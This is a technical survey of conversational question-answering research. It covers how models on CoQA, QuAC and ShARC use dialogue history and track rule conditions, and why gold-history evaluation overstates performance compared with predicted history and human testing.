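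A high score on QuAC was also weak evidence that a method would do well elsewhere. Gekhman and colleagues trained models on as little as 1% of QuAC's training data. They also tested models trained on the full QuAC data on CoQA and on DoQA, a set of conversations based on online forums about cooking, films and travel. The last column is the average gain in F1 over the model without history, as a percentage of that model's score.

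| Method | F1, all of QuAC's training data | F1, 1% of the data | Gain on CoQA and DoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 60.4 | 45.0 | – |
| Transcript before the question | 65.8 | 43.9 | 11.4% |
| Rewritten question | 64.6 | 46.5 | 3.6% |
| Trained marks with turn numbers | 69.8 | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| MarCQAp | 70.2 | 48.2 | 19.6% |

The trained marks, which Qu and colleagues had developed further by adding turn numbers, were the best of the older methods on the full data, but with 1% of the data they did worse than using no history. Gekhman and colleagues think that the model needs many examples to learn what the marks mean and then adapts too closely to QuAC. MarCQAp's symbols are ordinary text and need no such training, which may be why its gains carried over. Rewriting did comparatively well with little data, but the rewriter had an advantage because it had learned from all of CANARD's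 training data.

### Choosing which turns to keep

Older turns may have lowered the early models' scores both because they were irrelevant and because they took up space. BERT reads a limited amount of text at once, so a long history placed in front of the question pushes out part of the passage. Qu and colleagues blame this for the sharp drop they saw beyond two turns. Longformer can read much more text at once. With it, Gekhman and colleagues got the best results from the plain transcript at six turns and from MarCQAp at nine, and longer histories did no harm. The early findings on how far back QuAC questions reach were therefore partly a result of the models' limits.

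Selecting relevant turns may still help. *BERT-CoQAC* (Zaib, Tran and colleagues, 2021) kept an earlier turn only if it was similar enough to the current question, and scored 65.1 on QuAC. Without the selection, it scored between about 61.6 and 63.4 depending on how many turns it received, with no steady gain or loss as turns were added.

Zaib, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Select the Relevant History Turns in Conversational Question Answering*, select turns by what they are about. In one example, a student asks who founded the band Jal, where one of the founders was born, when the band started, and then "What was their first album?" The turn about the founder's birthplace doesn't help answer the last question, so a good system should drop it.

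The paper reports that selection beat rewriting by 0.8 to 2.0 points with four reading models. For three of them, though, the selection scores are identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for the same models as competitors, so those gains may come from the models' own ways of using history. The fourth model scored 1.4 points higher with selection than with rewriting.

They also added irrelevant turns, taken from conversations on the same topic but about other passages. Adding one turn lowered the score from 67.5 to 67.0, adding five lowered it to 62.5, and adding eleven lowered it to 52.4. Real conversations rarely contain so much unrelated material, but the test shows that the model could not reliably tell which turns mattered. Even selecting the relevant turns perfectly would not track dialogue state, because selection passes old turns on unchanged, including any that the user has since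 corrected.

Rewriting has remained popular because it is practical. *Building Open-Retrieval Conversational Question Answering Systems by Generating Synthetic Data* (2025) calls it the dominant approach to conversation history and notes that it takes less computing and data than training a search system to read the whole conversation. General assistants usually receive the passage and the transcript as plain text, with no marks on the earlier answers. They could still find the last answer in the passage by matching its words, then read on from there. Researchers can check for this with the repeat attack, which changes only the passage.

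## Models that track which conditions of a rule are settled (2019 to 2025)

The CoQA and QuAC models described so far receive earlier turns as text or as marks in the passage, and keep no separate record of what the conversation has settled. From 2019, several teams built such a record into their ShARC models, usually as a list of the rule's conditions with a status for each. The best micro accuracy on ShARC's test set rose from 61.9% in 2018 to 77.9% in 2023. Tracking accounts for only part of that gain, because the later models also use stronger language models.

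### E3: which conditions have come up

*E3* (Zhong and Zettlemoyer, 2019) presents a model that works in four steps. In the paper's example, a user asks, "Do I need to pay UK tax on my pension?" According to the rule text, people who aren't UK residents usually don't pay UK tax on their pensions, but the UK always taxes its civil service pensions. The adviser has already asked whether the user is a UK resident, and the user said no.

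The model first extracts the conditions. BERT encodes the question, rule text, scenario and history together, and the model estimates how likely a condition is to start or end at each word. Here it should pick out "UK resident" and "UK civil service pensions". ShARC doesn't mark the conditions in its rule texts, so Zhong and Zettlemoyer made training labels by matching each follow-up question in a dialogue tree with the most similar stretch of the rule.

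Next, the model checks whether each condition has already come up. It calculates the word-overlap F1 between the condition and the scenario, and between the condition and the most similar earlier question. "UK resident" shares two words with "Are you a UK resident?", which gives an F1 of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. "UK civil service pensions" shares only "UK" and gets 0.22. The paper calls this score entailment, a term for one statement following from another, but the score doesn't depend on whether the user answered yes or no. It reflects what the adviser has asked about, and the model can learn whether the user meets the condition only from BERT's encoding of the history.

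In the third step, the model chooses between Yes, No, Irrelevant and asking a question, based on a summary of BERT's output. The overlap scores only help it pick a condition to ask about. Finally, an editor turns the chosen condition into a question by adding text before and after it, here "Are you receiving" and a question mark.

E3 had a micro accuracy of 67.6% on the test set, four points above BERT-QA. Removing the overlap scores left its accuracy on the development set unchanged at 68.0%, as expected, since the decision step doesn't use them. The scores did help E3 ask about the right condition. In a version without the editor, removing them lowered the BLEU score for sequences of up to four words from 46.2 to 40.3.

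Many of E3's mistakes came from poor tracking of conditions. Zhong and Zettlemoyer examined 100 of its 726 wrong decisions on the development set. In 23, the model gave an answer while a necessary condition it had extracted was still unsettled. In 19, it had asked about everything it needed but drew the wrong conclusion, and in 18 it asked about a condition that was already settled. Only 13 involved a failure to extract a condition.

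### The Explicit Memory Tracker: a status for each sentence

The Explicit Memory Tracker, or EMT, gives each sentence or bullet point of the rule text its own slot in a memory. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Memory Tracker with Coarse-to-Fine Reasoning for Conversational Machine Reading*, describe how the model reads the user's question, the scenario and each turn of the history in order, and updates every slot after each one:

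new slot = old slot + g × proposed change

g is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the new information matches the sentence and what the slot already contains. A reply about earnings should change the slot for the earnings condition and leave the others almost unchanged. The model then classifies each slot as entailed (the condition is met), contradicted (it is failed) or unknown, and uses the slots to choose its response.

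ShARC has no labels for these states, so the team also created the labels. They matched each follow-up question with a sentence of the rule, took the user's reply as that sentence's state, and labelled the remaining sentences unknown.

One rule says who qualifies for Statutory Maternity Pay. EMT's predicted states changed as follows:

| Condition | At the start | After "yes" on earnings | After "no" on notice |
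|---|---|---|---|
| Earns at least £113 a week | Unknown | Met | Met |
| Gave the correct notice | Unknown | Unknown | Failed |
| Gave proof of pregnancy | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Has worked for the employer long enough | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Model's response | Ask about earnings | Ask about notice | No |

The model is right to stop with two conditions unknown, because a woman must meet all four to qualify.

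EMT's micro accuracy on the test set was 69.1%, only 1.5 points above E3's. (The paper's abstract gives 74.6% as the micro accuracy, but its results table shows that this is the macro accuracy.) Gao and colleagues studied 104 of EMT's errors on the development set. The model had the wrong states in 40, had the right states but drew the wrong conclusion in 23, and misinterpreted the scenario in 24. In the other 17, a single sentence contained several conditions, and one slot can't record that the user meets one condition while another is still open.

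### Discern and the graph model: clauses and how they combine

*Discern* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the same team's next model, uses an existing program to split sentences into clauses. Under one rule, an employer can't deduct money from the final pay of a worker who took too much leave, unless the two agreed on this in writing first. The program separates the two conditions and one outcome in the sentence that states this rule. About 65% of ShARC's instances have conditions inside ordinary sentences like this one, and the rest have bullet points.

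Discern compares each clause with everything the user has provided and with the other clauses, then scores it as met, failed and unknown. It has a learned vector for each state and adds the three together, weighted by their scores. The decision step receives this sum and a representation of the clause, so its decision depends directly on the predicted states, unlike E3's. Discern reached a micro accuracy of 73.2% on the test set.

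The model still has to work out whether a rule needs all its conditions or just one. *Dialogue Graph Modeling for Conversational Machine Reading* (Ouyang, Zhang and Zhao, 2020) represents this with graphs. Its model, DGM, uses a parser to label the relation between clauses. "Continuation" often means that both conditions must hold, and "alternation" that either is enough. The clauses and their relations become points in a graph, with another point for the scenario connected to all of them. A neural network passes information along these connections. A second graph links words within and across clauses. DGM then predicts whether each clause is met, failed or unknown, much as Discern does. The parser is a weakness, with an F1 of only 55 on its own task.

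Two later models also learn the state of each clause. *ET5* (2022) trains one network to predict the states and write the response, but the part that writes the response doesn't receive the predicted states. BiAE, the model in *Explicit Alignment and Many-to-many Entailment Based Reasoning for Conversational Machine Reading*, first learns which sentence of the scenario or turn of the history is relevant to each clause. It led the leaderboard when the paper came out in 2023.

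| Model | Language model it builds on | Micro accuracy, test set | Macro accuracy, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-QA (2019) | BERT | 63.6% | 70.8% |
| E3 (2019) | BERT | 67.6% | 73.3% |
| EMT (2020) | BERT | 69.1% | 74.6% |
| Discern (2020) | RoBERTa, base size | 73.2% | 78.3% |
| DGM (2020) | ELECTRA, large size | 77.4% | 81.2% |
| ET5 (2022) | T5 | 76.3% | 80.5% |
| BiAE (2023) | DeBERTaV3 | 77.9% | 81.1% |

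DGM beat Discern by 4.2 points on the test set, but it used a larger and newer language model. When Ouyang and colleagues ran both systems with each of six language models on the development set, DGM led by between 0.2 and 1.4 points. Replacing RoBERTa with the large ELECTRA raised Discern's score from 74.9% to 77.2%, so the language model contributed more than DGM's graphs did.

### What happens without the tracking

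Most of these teams also tested their models with the tracking part removed. The figures are micro accuracy on the development set:

| Model | Part removed | Complete model | Without the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | Overlap scores | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| EMT | Memory | 71.4% | 67.4% |
| EMT | Training on the states of sentences | 71.4% | 67.8% |
| Discern | States as input to the decision | 75.0% | 73.0% |
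| DGM | Both graphs | 78.6% | 71.7% |
| BiAE, base size | Training on alignment and states | 76.2% | 72.6% |

Tracking added between zero and four points, excluding DGM, whose graphs represent relations between clauses and not their states. Removing the states from Discern lowered its score by 2.0 points, about as much as replacing RoBERTa with the older BERT (1.9). EMT's memory seems to have helped only when the model was also trained on the states, since it did no better with an untrained memory than with none.

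DGM's score fell 6.9 points to 71.7% when its graphs were removed, but this overstates what the graphs add. Discern, which has no graphs, reached 77.2% with the same language model. Removing a part from a finished model can damage the rest of it, so a comparison with a good model built without that part is more informative.

A small loss has two possible explanations. The language model also reads the whole history, so it may work out the states internally without being asked to report them. The ablation would then remove only an explicit copy of the state and underestimate how much tracking matters. Alternatively, the model may not need the states, because the regularities that Verma and colleagues found often lead to the right response.

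BiAE's results give some support to the second explanation. Its developers compared the predicted state of every clause with its label. BiAE had every state right in 45% of its correct decisions and 24% of its incorrect ones. The developers conclude that good decisions depend on getting all the states right, and the difference suggests that states matter. But at least one state was wrong in 55% of the correct decisions, and the average share of clauses BiAE got right was almost the same for correct decisions (75%) as for incorrect ones (72%).

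Some of those wrong states are harmless, since a clause may not affect the answer. The labels also come from automatic matching and contain errors. Even so, a ShARC score is a poor measure of how well a system tracks conditions.

### The history is easier than the scenario

Gao and colleagues separated the two places where Discern can learn about the user. Leaving out Irrelevant instances, which it almost always got right, they measured its accuracy on the development set:

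| Instances | Decisions | States of clauses |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant questions | 73.6% | 86.4% |
| History but no scenario | 79.3% | 92.4% |
| Scenario but no history | 63.5% | 82.8% |
| Scenarios replaced by the replies they were based on | 84.9% | 91.5% |

Tracking conditions was easier from the history than from a scenario, probably because the history already pairs each condition with a "yes" or "no", so the model mainly has to match the question to the right clause. With a scenario, the model has to infer the reply, and it usually labelled the clause unknown instead. Its macro accuracy on states was only 59.4% for instances with a scenario.

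In the last row, the team replaced each scenario with the follow-up questions and replies behind it, and 43% of the wrong decisions disappeared. A system can make these errors even if it remembers the conversation perfectly. In one example, the user says, "My home was flooded", and Discern does not treat this as settling a condition about repairing a home after a disaster. Of 100 errors on scenarios, 46 involved common sense or outside knowledge, 27 a paraphrase, 15 numbers and 12 dates. The 15% of decisions that were still wrong with all the replies supplied probably come mostly from misreading the rule's structure.

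Ouyang and colleagues report that on 761 development instances with a scenario and no history, DGM got 75.0% right and Discern 60.2%, a difference of about 113 decisions. Over the whole development set, however, DGM got only about 84 more right than even the weaker version of Discern. If both figures are right, Discern did better than DGM on the instances that have a history.

The mix of rules also limits what ShARC can test. By Gao and colleagues' count, 569 of the 2,270 development instances have a rule with a single condition, 698 have a rule that needs every condition, and 726 have a rule that needs any one condition. Only 277, or 12%, have a rule that combines "and" with "or". For the other 88%, the number of questions asked and the last reply are enough to determine the state if no scenario has settled a condition.

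Discern got 73.3% of decisions right on mixed rules and 74.5% on rules that need every condition. This is mild evidence that it used more than the last reply and the number of turns, since a system relying only on those should have had more trouble with mixed rules. Discern did worst, at 70.0%, on rules where any one condition is enough, and the team traced this to scenarios in which the user had already supplied the deciding fact. They report these figures only for the complete model. Testing the version without states on the mixed rules would have been more informative.

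### Finding the rule as well

In ShARC the system always receives the right rule text, though people who ask whether they qualify for something rarely supply it. OR-ShARC, a 2021 revision, removes the text, so the system has to search 651 rules for the right one. *Towards End-to-End Open Conversational Machine Reading* (2022) presents this as the more realistic and more difficult task.

ShARC's test set was still secret, so OR-ShARC redivides the public data into 17,936 training, 1,105 development and 2,373 test instances, according to *Smoothing Dialogue States for Open Conversational Machine Reading* (2021). In the development and test sets, about half the instances concern rules that also appear in the training data, so scores are not comparable with those on the original dataset, where every test rule is new. For a familiar rule, a system may have seen much of the dialogue tree in training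 and could remember which question comes next without working out which conditions are still unsettled. Accuracy on the instances with unseen rules is therefore better evidence that a system tracks conditions.

The system in *Bridging The Gap* (2022) searches for rules without using the conversation history. It retrieves the 20 rule texts most relevant to the user's question and scenario, then passes them to a second model that does use the history. This makes the state harder to track, since the second model must work out which of several rules the earlier follow-up questions were about. The search can also cause errors unrelated to dialogue. If it misses the right rule, the second model has the wrong list of conditions however well it follows the conversation.

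### Language models and logical formulas

General language models did badly on ShARC at first. In 2023, BiAE's developers tested GPT-3.5-turbo on the development set. Its micro accuracy was 35.6% with instructions alone and 41.1% with two worked examples, while Verma and colleagues' three-rule program scored 63.7%. Alpaca, a small open model, reached a micro accuracy of 51.8% but a macro accuracy of only 37.7%. These models are long out of date, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

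Erwin and colleagues took a different approach in 2025 by having a language model translate the rule into a logical formula and leaving the decision to ordinary program code. Their system, LDPC, works as follows:

1. It measures how similar the question and the rule text are in meaning and answers Irrelevant if the score is below 0.25.
2. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, breaks the rule into yes/no questions, keeping those already in the history.
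3. The same model combines the questions into a formula with "and", "or" and "not". The system does this several times and chooses the most common version.
4. A smaller model decides whether the scenario answers each remaining question. Answers in the history count as they stand.
5. The program evaluates the formula with three values: true, false and maybe.

In this logic, false is lower than maybe, and maybe is lower than true. "And" takes the lowest value of its parts, and "or" takes the highest. If the result is maybe, the system asks about the first open condition that could affect the answer.

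The insulation grant with the mixed rule shows why this is a real record of state. People qualify if they own a home built before 1930 or receive a disability benefit:

(owns home and built before 1930) or receives benefit

For the owner of a newer home who hasn't yet been asked about the benefit, the formula is (true and false) or maybe. The part in brackets is false, so the result is maybe and the system asks about the benefit. For someone who doesn't own a home or receive the benefit, the formula is (false and maybe) or false, which is false, so the answer is No. The formula gives the two users different results, although both have answered the same number of questions and given the same last reply.

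LDPC depends partly on ShARC's training data. Its prompts contained 20 examples, 18 of them based on rules from the training set, and its scenario-reading model was trained on ShARC. On the original development set, LDPC scored 79.0% in micro accuracy and 79.7% in macro accuracy, close to the 80.5% and 83.2% of the large version of BiAE. On the test set, LDPC fell to 70.2% and 72.8%, which put it between EMT and Discern in micro accuracy, while BiAE's micro accuracy was only 2.6 points lower than on the development set. LDPC's follow-up questions also matched the references poorly, partly because it had not learned the annotators' wording. Its BLEU score for sequences of up to four words was 23.3 on the test set, against BiAE's 51.6.

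LDPC has fewer ways than trained models to exploit the regularities in ShARC. Its final step can't count turns or repeat the last reply, and it can't learn that an empty history and scenario usually mean Irrelevant, because it checks relevance by comparing the texts. This probably explains why its macro accuracy on the development set was barely higher than its micro accuracy, while trained systems gained three to five points from the Irrelevant class. These shortcuts may therefore account for part of the gap between LDPC and BiAE on the test set, but LDPC's mistakes in reading rules also contribute. Of the 160 errors that Erwin and colleagues examined, 29% came from the formula, 28% from answering the questions, and 19% from breaking down the rule.

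They also tested the translation step separately on 193 rules from QA4PC, a dataset that adds expert-written questions and formulas to part of ShARC. Given the questions, Llama 3 70B wrote a formula equivalent to the reference about 92% of the time. When it had to write the questions as well, the rate fell to between 40% and 45%. Some of the mismatches may be reasonable alternatives, since people can divide the same rule into questions in different ways. But a wrong formula can produce mostly right decisions. In the original version of the grant, which requires an old home, ownership and a low income, a formula that ignores income gives the correct response at five of the seven nodes of the tree.

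## Testing with the model's own earlier answers (2020 to 2022)

ShARC's official scores and nearly all published scores on CoQA and QuAC use gold history, so a system always continues from people's earlier turns, never its own. A chatbot in real use has only its own earlier answers. If it wrongly names Cuccinelli as the Democratic candidate in Virginia and the user then asks "Who is his opponent?", "his" refers to the wrong man. In a CoQA test, the gold history would replace the mistake with "McAuliffe" before the system reads the next question. Critics therefore object that these benchmarks test whether a system can read a correct transcript and add one answer to it, which is easier than holding a conversation.

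*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for the two ways of testing. P is the passage, M is the model, and Aᵢ is the model's answer to question i. An asterisk marks questions and answers that people wrote for the dataset.

Gold history: Aᵢ = M(P, Q\*₁, A\*₁, …, Q\*ᵢ₋₁, A\*ᵢ₋₁, Q\*ᵢ)

Predicted history: Aᵢ = M(P, Q\*₁, A₁, …, Q\*ᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ₋₁, Q\*ᵢ)

In the second formula, the earlier answers have no asterisks, but the questions still do. In a real conversation the questions would change too, because people react to what they have just heard.

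Gold history gives every system the same input for each question, and a mistake lowers the score only once. It also matches some real uses. Siblini, Sayil and Kessaci (2021), in *Towards a more Robust Evaluation for Conversational Question Answering*, point out that a program might only suggest answers to a customer support agent, who corrects them before replying. A chatbot that works alone needs a different test. *Conversational Search* (2020), the report of a Dagstuhl research seminar, acknowledges that a fixed history limits how well a test can show whether a system recovers from its own failures.

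### How far the scores fell

Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues (2020), in *Do not let the history haunt you*, tested SDNet, the Microsoft model, on CoQA's development set. Its F1 was 76.0 with gold history and 71.6 with predicted history. (The paper's text gives the first figure as 76.6.)

In one of the stories, a girl and her dog walk into the woods. The questioner asks how the girl felt (scared), then "How about the dog?" (acting very interested), then "How did he feel?" (he was interested). SDNet got the question about the dog wrong under both procedures, answering "little". With gold history, the correct answer replaced "little", and SDNet got the next question right. With its own "little" in the history, it answered "was thinking of turning back", which describes the girl. The gold history showed who "he" was, but it also contained the answer to the next question, so SDNet could have copied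 it.

The size of the fall depended heavily on the length of the question. Mandya and colleagues measured this on the children's stories, counting length in tokens, which are roughly words:

| Length of question | F1, gold history | F1, predicted history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 tokens | 63.4 | 38.2 |
| 3 or 4 | 59.9 | 50.3 |
| 5 or 6 | 61.0 | 54.9 |
| 7 to 9 | 60.2 | 56.5 |
| 10 or more | 60.2 | 60.4 |

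A wrong earlier answer can ruin a question like "Where?", while a long question usually makes sense alone. This is good evidence that SDNet used the content of earlier answers on short questions. It also shows that an average over all questions can hide a large weakness.

Predicted history lowered scores by 5.7 points in conversations of fewer than 12 turns and by 6.8 points in longer ones. If errors built up over a conversation, the drop should be larger in long conversations, but the difference was small. This may be because SDNet's input included only the latest two turns, so a mistake stopped affecting answers after two more questions unless it had caused another mistake.

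Siblini and colleagues found a larger drop on QuAC. They tested two of Qu and colleagues' BERT models, which mark the earlier answers in the passage. When the marked answers were the model's own predictions, F1 fell from 63.4 to 53.5 for one model and from 64.4 to 54.2 for the other, whose marks include turn numbers. BERT without any history scored 54.4, so marking predicted answers gave no benefit.

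They traced part of the problem to a habit the models had learned from gold history. Answers in QuAC rarely overlap, so a model can improve its guesses by avoiding text that has already served as an answer. Even BERT without history rose from 54.8 to 56.9 when the team barred it from choosing words in the earlier answers. To see whether the models with marks had learned this too, the team marked the correct answer to the current question as if it were an earlier answer. The models' scores dropped to 41.7 and 40.7. In a real conversation, this habit can turn one mistake into two, because a model that wrongly picks a sentence early on will tend to avoid it later, when it is the right answer.

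Both teams tried training models partly on their own answers. On the children's stories, this raised SDNet's score with predicted history from 54.1 to 59.1, compared with 61.6 with gold history. On QuAC, the best result was 58.1. But Siblini and colleagues got 58.3 from a simpler BERT model that received the earlier questions and none of the answers, so its score is the same with gold or predicted history. Nothing else the team tried with predicted history did better, although Qu and colleagues had found that adding the earlier questions barely improved scores when the model already had the gold answers.

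Later papers adopted this criticism. *Realistic Conversational Question Answering with Answer Selection based on Calibrated Confidence* (2023) treats a model given the gold history as an unrealistic reference point and evaluates the other models with their own earlier answers as history. *Consistency Training by Synthetic Question Generation for Conversational Question Answering* (2024) labels any model that uses gold answers "unrealistic settings."

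### People talking to four models

Li and colleagues tested four models in real conversations, in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk asked them about 100 passages from QuAC's development set. As in QuAC, the workers couldn't see the passage. They saw the titles of the article and section, some background and the first question from the original conversation. They asked between 8 and 12 questions per conversation, for a total of 15,059 questions in 1,446 conversations.

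BERT, the simplest of the four models, takes the latest two turns as input, followed by the question. GraphFlow uses a neural network to connect the question, the history and the passage. HAM, by Qu and colleagues, learns which earlier turns matter most. ExCorD is trained on both the original questions and stand-alone rewrites of them, and had the best QuAC score of the four.

After each conversation, the worker read the passage and judged the answers. These judgments were biased. Workers often marked "cannot answer" as wrong without checking, and accepted any date as the answer to "When was it?" So the team had two more people judge each answer. They first read the passage and the question, without the model's answer, and decided whether the passage answered the question. If it did, they saw the model's answer and marked it as correct or not. The final judgment was the majority of the three.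 Agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.60, partly because short questions can be ambiguous.

The table compares these results with the automatic tests. The last two automatic tests use predicted history and repair some of the questions, as explained below.

| Test | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold history (F1) | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Predicted history (F1) | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
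| Predicted history, rewritten questions (F1) | 54.5 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 61.9 |
| Predicted history, replaced questions (F1) | 54.2 | 47.8 | 57.1 | 61.7 |
| Human questioners (accuracy) | 82.6% | 81.0% | 87.8% | 87.9% |

The accuracies are not comparable with the F1 scores, because human judges accept any good answer, while F1 measures only word overlap with the reference answers. People also asked the models more open questions, which are easier.

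GraphFlow beat BERT by 1.7 points with gold history, where the earlier answers come from the dataset, but lost to it by 1.6 points with human questioners. ExCorD's lead over HAM shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1. Li and colleagues conclude that gold history doesn't reflect how models do in conversations with people.

The reversal between GraphFlow and BERT is weaker evidence than it looks. With about 3,700 questions for each model, chance could produce a difference of up to about 1.8 points. The two models also faced different questions, because people's questions depended on the model's earlier answers. BERT answered "cannot answer" 42.3% of the time and GraphFlow 14.7%. People who get few answers have little to follow up on, and 34.6% of the questions they asked BERT had no answer in the passage, compared with 20.6% for GraphFlow. BERT recognised 95.2% of its unanswerable questions, and GraphFlow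 recognised 72.5% of its own.

On answerable questions, GraphFlow was right 83.2% of the time and BERT 75.9%. If 20.2% of each model's questions had been unanswerable, as in the original QuAC data, GraphFlow would have scored 81.0% and BERT 79.8%. So BERT won mainly because a larger share of its questions were unanswerable, and it was good at those.

BERT's weakness on answerable questions has more to do with following a conversation. In one example, the first question is whether Vortex I, a rock festival in Oregon, was popular, and the fourth is "Who played at the festival?" BERT, which could see only the latest two turns, replied that it couldn't answer, while the other three models listed the bands. BERT was also the weakest on answerable questions when tested with gold history. But GraphFlow was level with ExCorD at the top in that test, and came third with human questioners.

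### Prepared questions that no longer fit

Predicted history is also flawed because the questions come from a conversation in which someone else gave the answers. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021) notes, in a comment on Siblini and colleagues' work, that the test keeps the user's reaction to the gold answer because nobody knows how that user would have reacted to the model's answer.

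Li and colleagues checked 100 QuAC conversations in which ExCorD's own answers served as history and found that 23% of the questions had become invalid. They sorted these into three kinds:

- **Unresolved references (44.0%).** The student asks what the first song of the band Frenzal Rhomb was. The teacher answered "Punch in the Face", but the model says that it cannot answer. The next question is "How did it fare?", and "it" no longer refers to anything.
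- **Incoherent questions (39.1%).** The student asks whether the preacher Billy Graham succeeded in becoming a chaplain. The teacher's answer was that he caught mumps, while the model's answer begins with a period of recuperation in Florida. The student then asks, "Did he retire after his mumps diagnosis?", although nobody has mentioned mumps. A person could still answer from the passage, but the question makes no sense as a reply.
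- **Changed answers (16.9%).** Asked for other interesting aspects of the band Testament, the teacher said that Steve Di Giorgio had returned. The model says that the bassist Greg Christian had left again. The next question, "What happened following this change in crew?", is now about a different event and has a different correct answer.

Many of these questions became invalid even though the model had not made a mistake. In 37.0% of the unresolved references, the model had given a good answer to an open question, but not the one the teacher gave. In another 13.6%, the teacher's answer was longer and the next question depended on the extra part. The drop in score from gold to predicted history therefore comes partly from these differences from the teacher's answers and partly from real mistakes.

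The team tried to repair the unresolved references. They ran each question twice through a program that works out what pronouns and similar words refer to, once with gold history and once with predicted history. If the results differed, they treated the question as invalid and either put the right name into it or replaced it with the human rewrite from CANARD. In the Frenzal Rhomb example, the first method would replace "it" with "Punch in the Face".

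The repairs changed every model's score by less than two points and didn't change the ranking. One reason is that the method fixed only about half of the invalid questions. The detector found 72% of them, and 68% of those were rewritten correctly. Some repairs were odd, such as changing "Did they arrest him for doing this?" to "Did they arrest Phillip Harvey Spector for doing pulled?" The other two kinds of invalid question also remained. The human rewrites used for replacement are long, and their extra details can mislead a model.

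Li and colleagues also compared the models in pairs, passage by passage, and checked how often each automatic test gave the same winner as the human judges. Rewriting matched the judges best for most pairs and gold history worst. No test reached 70% agreement for any pair, and chance agreement would be about 50%. Predicted history, with or without repairs, is thus a better guide than gold history to which model people would find more accurate, but still a rough one.

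### Gold history in tests of language models

Test suites for general language models nevertheless kept gold history. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM, is a large suite from Stanford that includes QuAC. For each conversation, a program picks one question at random and puts the earlier questions and the teacher's answers before it, to "simulate question answering in the context of dialogue". There are always at least two earlier question-answer pairs. The prompt also contains the title, the background paragraph and the section. The model writes a free-form answer, which is scored by F1. For questions without an answer, replies such as "Do not know" count as correct.

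This turns a conversation into a single prompt, and the model never answers a second question. *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023) describes a similar use of CoQA, with prompts containing the passage, the preceding turns with their reference answers, and the current question.

The earlier question-answer pairs also show a language model what form its answers should take. A general assistant tends to reply in full sentences, but three or four short extracts from the passage may be enough to make it reply with short extracts too. With predicted history, the earlier turns contain the model's own long replies instead.

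*CoDi*, by Huber, Einolghozati and colleagues at Meta (2024), reports results consistent with this. It tested small language models on both datasets with both kinds of history, scoring CoQA by recall, which doesn't penalise long answers, and QuAC by F1. The first two models in the table have 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on the human conversations in the two datasets. Microsoft's Phi-3 has 3.8 billion. The last two have 7 billion; one is a general assistant, and the other was trained on a million conversations written by a larger model.

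| Model | CoQA, gold | CoQA, predicted | QuAC, gold | QuAC, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on first turns only | 77.3 | 73.7 | 36.7 | 30.8 |
| Trained on whole conversations | 85.2 | 82.5 | 47.2 | 41.0 |
| Phi-3 | 89.0 | 78.8 | 34.6 | 16.2 |
| General assistant | 85.0 | 82.8 | 26.0 | 17.6 |
| Trained on synthetic conversations | 91.0 | 89.3 | 39.6 | 37.4 |

Phi-3 lost more than half its QuAC score with predicted history, and the general assistant lost a third. The three models trained on this kind of conversation lost between 2 and 6 points. Real mistakes may explain some of these losses. But Phi-3 had the second-best CoQA score with gold history, so it can clearly read a passage. Much of its loss on QuAC probably comes from the form of its answers.

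The model in the first row was trained on only the first question of each conversation, but still reached 91% of the CoQA recall and 78% of the QuAC F1 of the model trained on all turns. It also saw far fewer questions in training, which accounts for some of the remaining gap.

Huber and colleagues cite other work in which a general assistant with 70 billion parameters scored 32.5 on QuAC with gold history. The 2018 baseline scored about 60. The assistant surely doesn't read worse than a 2018 program, so the gap reflects the word-overlap F1 metric more than reading ability.

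In *Let the LLMs Talk*, Abbasiantaeb, Kanoulas and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play the teacher and answer 359 QuAC questions by copying text from the section. Its answer was identical to the human teacher's for 21.4% of the questions, overlapped with it for another 29.5%, and was different for the remaining 49.0%. Crowd workers who compared the answers agreed that GPT-4's was more correct in 38.6% of comparisons and that the human teacher's was in 11.3%. They preferred GPT-4 overall in 87.7% of conversations. GPT-4 had an advantage because it could select several stretches of text, while the human teachers could select only one. Still, a model can get a poor F1 score for giving better answers than the references.

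### CoQA and QuAC in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the datasets, but not always as tests of conversation. *Towards Adaptive Context Management for Intelligent Conversational Question Answering* (2025) uses a version of CoQA with over 117,000 question-answer pairs, reworded to sound more like chat. It scores the answers with F1, BLEU and ROUGE, which all measure shared words.

*CHORD* (2026) uses CoQA to test a method for detecting false statements by language models. It takes only the first question of each story, which is a sensible way to keep near-duplicates out of its training and test data. The first question has no conversation history, so these CoQA results do not measure how well a model handles conversation.

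Newer conversation tests let models see their own answers. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) tests five open models on questions about pictures, with and without the conversation so far. When the models could see the conversation, one measure of invented content rose by 11.7 percentage points, and the answers covered less of the picture. The models tended to repeat and extend their own earlier claims instead of describing something new, which a test that used gold answers as the history would not have shown.

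### When the test is in the training data

Language models are trained on large collections of web text, which may include the benchmarks. For CoQA and QuAC, this contamination can take two forms, which have different effects.

A model may have seen a benchmark's passages in training without seeing the questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that an automatic check flagged over 90% of QuAC examples as possibly contaminated. In every overlap the team inspected by hand, the training data contained the source text but not the questions and answers. They concluded that the model had gained background information but could not have memorised the answer to a specific question. Such a model might know from training when Daffy Duck first appeared, but it would still have to work out what "that episode" means.

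The second form, in which the model has also seen the conversations, is worse for the test. A model that remembers the answer "1902" to "In what year?" after a certain exchange can answer without reading the passage or working out what the question refers to. Gold history could make this recall easier, because the prompt then repeats the published conversation word for word up to the question. With predicted history, the text soon differs from the original.

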